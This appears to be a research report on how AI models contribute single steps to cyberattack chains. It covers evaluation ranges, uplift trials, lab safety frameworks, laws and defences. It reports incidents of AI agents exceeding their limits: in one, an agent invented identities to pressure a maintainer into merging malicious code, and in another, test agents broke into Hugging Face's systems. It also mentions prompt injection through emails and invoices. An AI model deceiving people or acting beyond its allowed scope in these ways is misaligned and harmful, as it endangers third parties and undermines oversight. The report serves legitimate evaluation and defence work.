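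To build these ranges, the researchers started with 239 software flaws that an AI agent had already exploited one at a time, then looked for flaws that could be exploited in sequence. Software checks rejected 92.3% of the proposed combinations because the steps were incompatible. For example, an attack that only lets the intruder read files can't lead to one that requires running commands. Of the 1,840 combinations that looked compatible, an AI agent given the working method for every step completed only 62.4%.

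So links that work alone may not connect into a complete attack. The same presumably applies to links that depend on people, though nobody has checked this as systematically. An employee who opens a door gives an attacker different access from one who reveals a password, and only one may help with the next step. Jiang and colleagues kept only the ranges that an AI agent had completed at least once, so their failure rates may be too low for networks not selected this way.

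Some tests score breaking into a network separately from spreading through it. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on finding 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on spreading through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal network tasks.

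Each web task concerns one flaw, and the flaws are alternatives under an OR node, so an attacker needs only one of them. Against a company with five such flaws, an independent 16.1% chance at each would give the attacker a 58% chance of getting in. Multiplying these two figures to get about 5% therefore doesn't give the share of attacks the system completes.

Liu and colleagues also tested the systems with hints, which they used to vary the difficulty. When the best system was given the vulnerable web pages and the type of flaw in each, its score doubled to 33.0%. Hints about the layout and weaknesses of the internal networks raised the other score to 46.3%. An insider could supply some of the same information, so these gains roughly indicate how much an insider might help an attacker who uses AI. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one might gain less from hints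 because it can find more of this information without them.

### Defenders that respond

A real company may notice an intruder and react. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added AI agents that defend the network while another AI agent attacks it. They report that this reduced the attacker's success from 41–100% to 0–55%.

Those two ranges don't compare quite the same things. The 41% comes from a set of eight undefended scenarios, in which the attacker captured 67 of 164 targets, and the researchers did not rerun all of them with a defender. The matched comparisons are more useful:

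| Scenario | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | All targets captured | None |
| Larger network, 30 machines | All targets captured | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines compromised | None |
| Company network, 13 machines | 11 compromised | About 45% fewer, and three times slower |

The results for the first two networks come from the most effective of three defensive arrangements, and three of the researchers work for the company that supplied the last two exercises. Even so, the differences are large enough to suggest that a company can learn little about its own risk from a success rate measured on an undefended range.

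A smaller defending model did worse on the company network, although it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one. The early detection didn't help because the model left the stolen passwords in place and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 machines again.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because any improvement in models helps both attackers and defenders. That may be true inside a network, but it is less convincing for an attack that involves people. A better model doesn't make a receptionist more careful, and an AI that monitors network traffic won't detect a visitor following someone through a door.

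### Where the tests begin and end

| Test | Where the attacker starts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | Taking data from a protected database |
| Cooling Tower | Inside the network | Completing an attack on a simulated industrial system |
| Zero Energy | Network access without a login, plus the accidental shortcut | Administrative control of the research section |
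| RangeFactory | A software flaw at the edge | Compromising three machines in turn |
| AgentCyberRange | A web application, or an entry point to an internal network | Proving a flaw, or spreading to more machines |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | A given entry point | Capturing targets or taking over machines |

None of these tests requires a model to deceive an employee, work with an insider or get an object into a building. Zero Energy has no real users. Some tests start the attacker inside the network, which assumes that a human or physical step has already succeeded. In the others, the attacker starts outside and can get in only through software.

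Evaluations also give industrial systems little coverage. Cooling Tower is the only range in the table that AISI built around operational technology, and its seven steps can't reproduce the months that attackers spent on the Ukrainian control systems. Three completions show that an AI model can sometimes get through a simulated industrial attack, but not that it could work out how an unfamiliar plant behaves or predict what its engineers would do when something went wrong.

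Stormbreaker, a new testbed for AI in power systems and other OT, could help with that. The U.S. Department of Energy developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and describes it in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Users can change one part of a test at a time, such as the model's instructions, its tools or the equipment around it, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

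Both methods suit the study of attack chains. Making a task harder until the model fails shows which step limits it, which a single pass mark would not. Changing one thing at a time could measure the value of inside knowledge, by running the same scenario with and without the documents a site engineer would have. The July announcement gave no scores and mentioned neither deceived people nor physical access. It said that operators can use the testbed to study AI in defence as well as attack.

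### Starting from an assumed foothold

The easiest way to include people in an evaluation is to assume they have already done their part of the attack. The Last Ones places the model inside the network, as if an employee had opened a malicious file or a visitor had plugged in a device. The evaluator can then measure the rest of the attack without deceiving anybody. Idaho National Laboratory's CCE method makes a similar assumption.

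A test of this kind costs little once the range exists. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total, at $168 a run. Such a test also raises few ethical problems if the range is properly sealed off.

However, the score assumes that the attacker already has a foothold. If the deception used to gain it works once in 50 attempts, the whole attack succeeds only 2% of the time, even with a score of 100%.

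The assumed foothold also has to resemble one that a person could provide. A trainee's login gives less access than an administrator's, and a device in a meeting room may be on a different part of the network from one in a control room. Designers can easily set a more favorable starting point than they intend, as happened with Zero Energy despite five months of work and an outside review.

A range that lets the model keep its foothold indefinitely can also give misleading results, because in practice a phone call to the employee might end a slow attack that succeeds on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. A team that reacted within 25 minutes, as KnowBe4's did, might have stopped it, unless the model had avoided detection or already moved to other machines.

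Evaluators could learn more from the method by running each attack from several starting points and comparing the scores, because a single score can't show how much inside access helps. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts from outside a company and in 90% with an ordinary employee's login. An insider would be very valuable to the attacker, and the company should worry about its help desk, which could be tricked into giving out a login. If the two figures were 85% and 90%, the model would hardly need an insider, and the company would do better to spend its money on securing the network.

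### Trials of people with and without AI

A human uplift trial gives an AI model to one group of people but not to a similar group, then compares how well the two groups do the same task. It comes closer to the removal test than the other methods here, because the only planned difference between the groups is access to the AI.

Testing an AI alone does not show how much it could help a person. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, and it notes that a person steering the model might improve the results. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of 8,000 machines in which a team of AI agents outperformed nine of ten human participants. That result does not show how well any of the ten would have done with the AI's help.

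Such trials need many participants. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% would take about 80 people in each group. If each spent 20 hours on the task, and their time cost the $500,000 a year that the Google DeepMind researchers assumed for security experts, the trial would cost around $800,000. Novices would cost less. But long attack chains rarely succeed, and detecting a rise from 1% to 4% would take more than 400 people per group. In practice, researchers would have to measure how far people got or how long each step took, instead of counting completed attacks.

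The results of such a trial might be out of date by the time it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve Zero Energy, but its successor solved it every time.

Zero Energy would also be a poor task for an uplift trial now. If the model succeeds in every run by itself, a skilled person with the model can't do better, and the trial would mostly measure how often people fail without it. A better trial would test steps that the models can't reliably complete alone, such as learning how a plant works or planning an attack that needs both a person and a program.

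Those are also the steps where a trial could do the most harm, because participants would practise something useful to real attackers. Using a fictional plant reduces the danger, and so does splitting the work so that no participant sees the whole plan. Researchers could publish the size of the uplift without the methods. Publishing full records of what people or agents did is riskier. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 records of AI agents attacking their ranges and suggest that the data could help train future attack agents.

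The size of the error would depend on the participants. Volunteers who risk nothing may give up sooner than criminals who expect to be paid. Volunteers also have only days, while the attackers in Ukraine had months. A short trial could exaggerate AI's contribution if people without AI would have caught up given more time. It could also miss a benefit that appears only over a long project.

### Exercises with human role-players

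An exercise can include the people whom capability evaluations leave out. Experts design a fictional company, hire role-players to work as its receptionists, help-desk staff and engineers, and let an attacking team attempt the whole sequence of steps. A harmless object can stand in for a planted device, because the exercise tests whether anyone stops the person carrying it. The earlier trial, in which AI systems telephoned participants who held made-up secrets, was a small exercise of this kind that covered only one step.

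Hiring people makes these exercises expensive. Twenty role-players at $250 a day would cost $10,000 for a two-day run, about 60 times the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy. Experts' fees would be extra. An evaluator can reset a simulated network and run the same test a dozen times, but a receptionist who has just been fooled will be on guard the next day, so each run needs new people or a new deception.

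It is hard to tell whether such an exercise would make deception look too easy or too difficult. Role-players are suspicious because they know something is going to happen, but they won't lose their jobs if they let the wrong person in. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having human and AI attackers try to deceive similar groups of role-players and reporting the difference in results, because the artificial setting should affect both results in roughly the same way.

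Insiders are harder to include in an exercise than deceived staff. Organizers can instruct a role-player to cooperate with the attacker, which shows how much a willing insider would help the attacker but not how many real employees would agree. Organizers also can't ethically threaten participants to find out how people behave under coercion.

An accident at AISI showed what can go wrong when a capable model can reach people. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with their safeguards off and internet access available. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person in charge to approve it, but that person refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting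 harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to infer that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. The agent seems to have treated a person as another route to the goal, much as Schneier's thief might target the owner instead of the lock.

The incident is evidence that a model may attempt a human link on its own initiative, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate. Most of the 19 recorded actions came from a single sustained effort by the model Mythos 5, and later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The targets also hadn't agreed to take part, a condition that no ethical experiment could reproduce.

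AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An exercise with role-players would need at least the same precautions. The agent should be able to contact only people who have consented, and a supervisor should be able to stop a message before it arrives. However, a model that can tell it is in a supervised exercise may not behave as it would in a real attack.

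### Joining separate measurements

The remaining option is to measure each step of the attack with whatever method suits it and combine the results in a risk model like SaferAI's. A field trial could measure deception, a cyber range could measure the digital step, and an exercise could measure the physical step. This is cheaper and safer than a full rehearsal because no single experiment has to contain the whole attack. Evaluators can also update a single figure when a new model appears.

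An estimate of the whole attack's chance of success is only as good as the worst estimate for any step. Suppose a deceptive message gives an attacker the necessary access in 1% to 3% of attempts. The model completed the digital part in 12 of 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would have a 3% chance of doing the same, so a range of 75% to 100% is reasonable. Nobody has properly measured how often the last step, disturbing the machinery as planned, succeeds, so suppose a wide range of 1% to 20%. The ranges for the message and the last step are invented.

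Multiplying the low estimates gives a 0.0075% chance that the whole attack succeeds, and multiplying the high estimates gives 0.6%, 80 times as much. If further runs showed that the digital part always works, the high result would still be 60 times the low one. If a study instead narrowed the estimate for the last step, the industrial one, to between 5% and 10%, the high result would be only eight times the low one. One good study of the industrial step would therefore improve the forecast much more than another hundred runs of the same cyber range.

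The measurements also have to describe the same situation. The German phishing trial counted clicks at a university, while Zero Energy starts with access to the network of a well-protected company. A click doesn't provide that access, and the company's staff may be harder to fool than students or lecturers. Jiang and colleagues found that more than a third of their apparently compatible chains failed when assembled. A risk model that combines deception and hacking only on paper doesn't test whether the steps work together.

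Evaluators could rehearse a few complete attack chains with role-players and compare the results with the model's forecast. Ten rehearsals would be too few to measure a 1% chance of success, but they could reveal a step that everybody had forgotten, or show that a foothold usually disappears before the next person is ready to use it.

### Does AI still supply only one link?

The strongest models can now carry out several stages of the kill chain in the digital part of an attack, rather than only one. On Zero Energy, the Astra models explored the network, found weaknesses, built tools and gained control without human help, much like the AI agents in the earlier example of a bribed employee and an engineer.

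How much of an attack still needs people depends on the attacker's goal. AI could supply almost every step of stealing files from a poorly defended company, so the attacker may need no one else. To damage a turbine in a particular way, an attacker still has to understand the turbine, and may need a person on site if its controls have no outside connection. Models that can complete Cooling Tower, a simulation without defenders, have begun to cover the industrial steps too, but they succeed only three times in ten.

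Attacks on well-defended networks may also need a person's help. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction, and AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because "hardened" covers networks of very different strength, and nobody at Zero Energy was watching the alerts. If a site's defenses stop the model from outside, a deceived or bribed employee could still make the attack possible.

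An AI model may also start a step that a person has to complete. The agent in AISI's incident chose a person to deceive, invented the identities and wrote the messages, work that a human attacker would otherwise have to do. Its plan still depended on someone approving the code. If models get better at finding and persuading people, the removal test will increasingly show AI choosing and organising the human steps of an attack while people carry them out.

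## How do safety frameworks and laws treat a model that supplies one step?

AI developers use test results to decide how much protection a model needs. The largest companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. The European Union and California have since written parts of this practice into law. Whether a model that supplies one step of an attack reaches any of these thresholds depends mostly on which step it supplies.

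### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and both during development and before release for a Critical model.

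A model can therefore be rated High or Critical for skill at a single step, if that step is finding and exploiting software flaws. A model skilled only at deception, such as one that could talk almost any help desk into resetting a password, wouldn't be rated Critical. It might be rated High for removing a bottleneck, but it fits neither of OpenAI's examples for that rating.

The framework mentions social engineering only under "long-range autonomy", a research category for which OpenAI has not set thresholds. Even there, the deception is part of an attack the model runs without a person directing it.

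The framework's first version had separate thresholds for persuasion. OpenAI dropped them in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria, which include severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and argued that the need for a society-wide response doesn't excuse the company. The old Critical threshold would have fit attack chains poorly anyway, because it required content that could convince "almost anyone" to act, while the criminals who robbed Arup had to convince one employee.

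In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests for this across five stages, from the idea to the release of a weapon, and considers the laboratory work a person would have to do. Its cyber thresholds have no equally explicit test of how much a model helps someone who already has other resources, such as a paid accomplice at a power station.

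Anthropic's policy has set its formal thresholds for risks other than cyber operations. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reports that the October 2024 version said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it noted that the policy still had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, and the thresholds Anthropic revised in May and July 2026 concern new chemical or biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

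Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses human attackers most directly. Under the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Harmful manipulation has a separate threshold. The previous version, from February 2025, required a model to cut the cost of an attack by a factor of ten or more. A model that helped with only one step could hardly have met that test. In Google DeepMind's estimates, the most expensive stage made up 36% of the cost of an average attack, so even making it free would have left 64%.

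AI companies' policies mention insiders mostly as a danger to the companies themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic (2026). That rule concerns employees who might steal a model, not a water company employee who lets an attacker in.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

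OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives evidence about finding and exploiting software flaws. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a newer benchmark of 20 flaws, and while working on those, Astra found and exploited two that nobody had reported.

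OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it any ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It took control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

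These results are good evidence that Astra meets the first half of the Critical definition. They also concern an important step in an attack, since an attacker can use an unknown flaw instead of a deceptive email or a bribe.

Astra's progress was uneven even within hacking. In tests by Irregular, it averaged 59% success on multi-stage attack scenarios, against 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. An attacker whose main difficulty was staying hidden would have gained very little from the new model, whatever its rating.

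None of the published tests behind the rating had Astra deceive an employee, work with an insider or disturb machinery. OpenAI's threat model is broader and includes disruption of industrial control systems as one of three catastrophes. For each, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs, including attackers with few resources. The published scores don't measure help to people or physical effects. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report internal and may have examined more than it has released.

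OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In response to the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users.

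### The European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules.

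The Code covers attack chains better than a list of abilities does. Developers that sign it must describe scenarios in which a model leads to serious harm, work out how those scenarios would unfold, and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. The scenarios can include a bribed employee or a planted device, but the Code largely leaves the choice to the developer. It also counts help to people, because its cyber category includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors.

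OpenAI has set three cyber tiers for this purpose. The lowest includes material technical help to active operations that use known methods, the middle covers substantial uplift to small organisations, and the top repeats the definition of Critical. The legal document is therefore clearer about human attackers than OpenAI's own framework is.

Deception does not fit neatly into either the cyber or the manipulation category. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI describes it mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and public opinion. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code's definition also covers deceiving high-stakes decision-makers, which might include a finance director but probably not a receptionist. Cyber tests could therefore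 leave out a phone call to a help desk in a cloned voice because it is deception, and work on manipulation could leave it out because it has only one listener.

SB 53 concerns models that "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Supplying one step could count as a material contribution, but the definition also restricts what the model must have done. Expert-level help to a person is enough for a biological or chemical weapon, but for a cyberattack the model must act without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed an AI through a plant's network and paid an employee to do the rest, the attack would probably not qualify under the cyberattack provision, regardless of the death toll.

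The single-incident rule also matters because forty frauds the size of the one at Arup would cost $1 billion in total, but no single one would come close to the limit.

| Rule | What the cyber line measures | Does help to a human attacker count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations | In principle |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploiting unknown flaws, or attacking hardened targets, without human help | No |
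| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | Yes |
| EU Code | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks | Yes |
| SB 53 | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | No |

Both laws target very large models. California's applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. The models that wrote the tailored emails in the German university trial ran on a single graphics card, and voice-cloning tools are probably far below both limits too. As a result, much of the AI that can already supply a deceptive step in an attack falls outside both sets of rules.

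### Are capability thresholds the right measure?

The main argument for thresholds is that a developer can check them before anyone is hurt, without predicting how many criminals will use the model or how well their victims will defend themselves. Risk models like SaferAI's depend on very uncertain estimates of such things, but an evaluator can find out within days whether a model can break into a particular browser. OpenAI adds that past incidents are a poor guide to harms that have never happened, so safeguards may have to be in place before the first incident. With Astra, the rating led to delays and restrictions before the public could use the model.

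Thresholds are less clear in practice than this suggests. OpenAI's framework gives no way to measure what counts as "hardened", so OpenAI's rating of Astra could seem to conflict with Irregular's results. Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already expressed moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, "especially for cyber".

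Critics also object that a threshold measures an ability in isolation, while the harm depends on where and how that ability is used. The same new exploit could flood a plant whose pumps have no independent cut-off, but not one where a float switch stops the pumps. A model that helps a little at every stage can also increase the harm without crossing any threshold.

Both sides are right, but about different decisions. A threshold works well as a warning because it is easy to check and is crossed early, but it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect or which safeguard would prevent the most. Judging those requires someone to place the ability in several complete attacks and see where it changes the outcome. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this.

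Anthropic has also moved in that direction. Since February 2026, its policy has included regular Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, and it published one in August (Anthropic, 2026). These reports address the objection about harm, but they again rely on the uncertain estimates that thresholds were meant to avoid.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. The same day, OpenAI called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The changes it described were about securing its training systems and catching misbehaviour by the models themselves. They would do little to measure how much a model helps an attacker who has human accomplices.

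### Compared with what?

Every claim about added risk needs a baseline. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker couldn't have caused it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Cheap deception could pass this test on cost, even though deception itself is not new.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 8% with the best model already on the market and 10% with a new one. The new model makes success five times as likely as the 2021 tools do, but only 25% more likely than the best existing model does.

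A company that wants to know what withholding its model would achieve needs the smaller figure. But if ten releases in a row each multiply the chance of success by 1.25, the chance rises more than ninefold (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and every company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. A fixed baseline shows this gradual rise, but once several models are far above the 2021 level, it can't show whether one more matters.

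OpenAI uses both comparisons. It measures some abilities against a 2021 baseline, but it may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents a company from matching the lowest standard on the market. Even if two companies each kept their safeguards just above the other's last position, neither could go lower than the rival that first released a model without comparable protection.

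For a model that supplies one step, the baseline should also include ways to do that step without AI, such as hiring an actor instead of using a deepfake tool.

### What one provider can see

Attackers rarely need to tell an AI company what they are planning. They might ask a model to translate a polite email in one request and summarise a pump controller's manual in another, which are everyday requests from translators and engineers.

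OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns in an account's behaviour as well as single requests, and may restrict or ban the account. It admits that this is a coarse tool, because security staff defending a network ask many of the same questions as attackers.

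Seeing two fragments of an attack together can make the attacker much easier to find. Suppose that of a million users, 10,000 ask for help researching a company's staff and 1,000 ask how a certain industrial controller works. If the two interests were unrelated, only about ten people would ask about both, and an investigator could look at each of them. The real number would be higher, because salespeople and job applicants have good reasons to ask about both. But if an attacker splits the questions between two AI companies, much as the Monterrey intruder did, neither company can connect them.

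Companies could recover some of these matches by sharing what they know about suspicious accounts, but not matches that involve open models on private computers. They would need a way to tell that two accounts belong to the same person, and attackers can use different names. Privacy promises also limit what companies can share, since OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data. A wrong match could cut an innocent engineer off from several services. Sharing information about weaknesses is easier because it doesn't have to identify anybody. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards.

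Published misuse reports also help by showing which steps attackers ask AI to do. Other companies can then look for the same pattern, and analysts can check their threat models. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts did this for hacking. But such reports usually can't show whether an email drafted with AI later led to a break-in. The victim may have the rest of the evidence, such as a record of a login at an odd hour or an unexpected visitor.

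## Where can defenders stop such attacks?

A company can't choose which AI model an attacker uses, but it does control its own payment rules, doors and pumps. If an attack needs four steps and one of them always fails, the attack fails however good the AI is. This is the main reason to defend the steps that AI doesn't perform.

Defenders only have to make a step harder, not block it completely. In the earlier four-stage example, AI made the whole attack four times as likely to succeed by improving stage A. A defender who cuts the chance of success at stage D from 30% to 7.5% cancels that increase without changing anything at A. Better defences at A could achieve the same, but the benefit may not last. Staff who have learned to notice an artificial voice must learn again when the voices improve, whereas better voices don't make a locked cabinet easier to open.

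### Confirming a request through another channel

The simplest defence against a fake voice or face is to call the supposed sender back on a number the company already had. An impostor who can imitate the finance director usually can't answer the director's phone. The FBI (2025) gives similar advice to anyone who hears from a known contact through a new number or platform. *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement*, a commentary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, advises companies to use a contact channel obtained independently of the message.

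The FBI also suggests listening to tone and word choice, but admits that cloned voices can sound nearly identical to real ones. Listeners in the voice-cloning experiment recognised only 61% of clones, so calling back is probably the better check. It has to be compulsory for certain requests, though, because an attack can remove the doubt that might prompt a call back, as the video call did at Arup.

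The second channel must also be out of the attacker's reach. The North Korean cryptocurrency thieves hijack the account of someone the target knows, so a reply through the same app goes to the thieves. An intruder who can edit the company directory could replace the number on file.

Calling back costs little compared with a large fraud. A company that checks 50 requests a week, at five minutes each and $60 an hour, would spend about $13,000 a year. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented one fraud the size of Arup's every 1,900 years.

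Requiring two people to approve a request adds a second judgement. Suppose a fake request fools each of two managers 10% of the time. If they judge it independently, it fools both only 1% of the time. But two managers on the same fake video call see the same faces. If the call fools the second manager in eight out of ten cases where it fools the first, it fools both 8% of the time, which is hardly better than with one manager. The second person should therefore check the request separately. Two-person approval also makes bribery riskier, because either person might report the offer.

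The FBI now wants a similar rule for companies' own AI tools. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or invoice that an AI tool reads, so the FBI says the tool must not be able to start payments, modify records or change system settings without a person's approval. This gives little protection if that person approves hundreds of actions a day without reading them.

### Training people to recognise deception

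Many organisations send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UCSD Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the failure rate of trained employees was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.6% of the control group clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy.

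The control group's failure rate averaged about 13.8% over the ten emails, so training would lower it to about 12.1%. If an attacker emailed ten employees who decided independently, the chance that at least one would click would fall from 77% to 72%.

The effect was small partly because more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. How recently someone had taken the annual security course made no difference.

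Ho and colleagues also cite a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees in which training pages made people more likely to fail, and a smaller one in which emails warning of consequences worked as well as training. Rozema and Davis studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology company and concluded that training was ineffective (*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, 2025). Even where results improve, the lessons may not be the cause, because *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that most participants in recent studies that found improvements hadn't read the training material.

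*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent result for training. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year, and anyone who fell for a test phishing email had to complete a short lesson. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. However, the study had no untrained comparison group, and the success rate of individual emails ranged from zero to 36%, so a different mix of emails could explain much of the fall.

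About 70% of those who failed once didn't fail again, which Tóth and colleagues also attribute to the lessons. But at the average failure rate of 5.1% per email, someone would get through seven more emails without a mistake 69% of the time, even if they learned nothing from the lesson.

Training may be more useful for getting people to report an attack. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* covers 19,341 university employees and attributes most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. Training pages that explicitly asked for reports could largely remove the rest of the repeat clicking. Employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, an email to 20 people who act independently has a 68% chance of being reported at least once, and the security team can then warn the others. If an attacker instead phones a single help-desk worker, no other recipient can report the call.

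### Hiring checks and staff under pressure

Planted insiders need a different defence, because they never have to fool anyone after they are hired. The FBI says no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean remote worker and recommends "identity in depth", which means combining many weak signs before and after hiring.

Combining signs helps, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and a check flags 60% of impostors and 10% of honest people. Used alone, the check flags three impostors and about 100 honest applicants. If a company ran five independent checks this accurate and investigated only applicants who failed at least three, it would catch 3.4 impostors on average and investigate about nine honest people.

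In practice the checks aren't independent. An honest applicant who has just moved house may fail several at once, and the FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate workers. A willing helper can also get an impostor through several checks. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports on a 62-year-old who let others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs. The scheme had limited success, even though a records check would have shown that both the identity and the clearance were real.

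According to the National Law Review, the FBI has also advised employers to hire and onboard in person as much as possible and to check whether applicants share contact details. Meeting in person prevents an applicant from using an AI-generated face, but the applicant could still send a helper.

Existing employees may need help more than checks. Someone who expects to be sacked for admitting a debt or a first small favour has a reason to hide it, and the attacker can then threaten to reveal it. A confidential contact who can arrange protection or financial advice gives the employee an alternative to complying. It is difficult to measure how well this works, because no attack happens when it succeeds.

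### Visitors and equipment

A receptionist can use the same callback rule by calling the person the visitor claims to be meeting. An escort then keeps the visitor away from sensitive equipment. If someone gets past both, locked cabinets and a network that refuses unknown devices can still stop a planted device from working. An AI-written cover story might help the visitor at reception, but it doesn't help them open a locked cabinet.

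These measures protect a building, but a remote employee's laptop may be in somebody's house. The FBI advises companies to look for the external hardware and remote-control software that North Korean workers use, but adds that legitimate remote work produces many of the same signs. Limiting a new employee's access, as KnowBe4 did, works without the company having to decide who is genuine.

### Between the office network and the machinery

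Separating IT from OT can force an attacker to replace a digital step, which AI may do well, with a physical one. If no connection crosses the boundary, someone has to carry the malicious software across, as an engineer reportedly did at Natanz.

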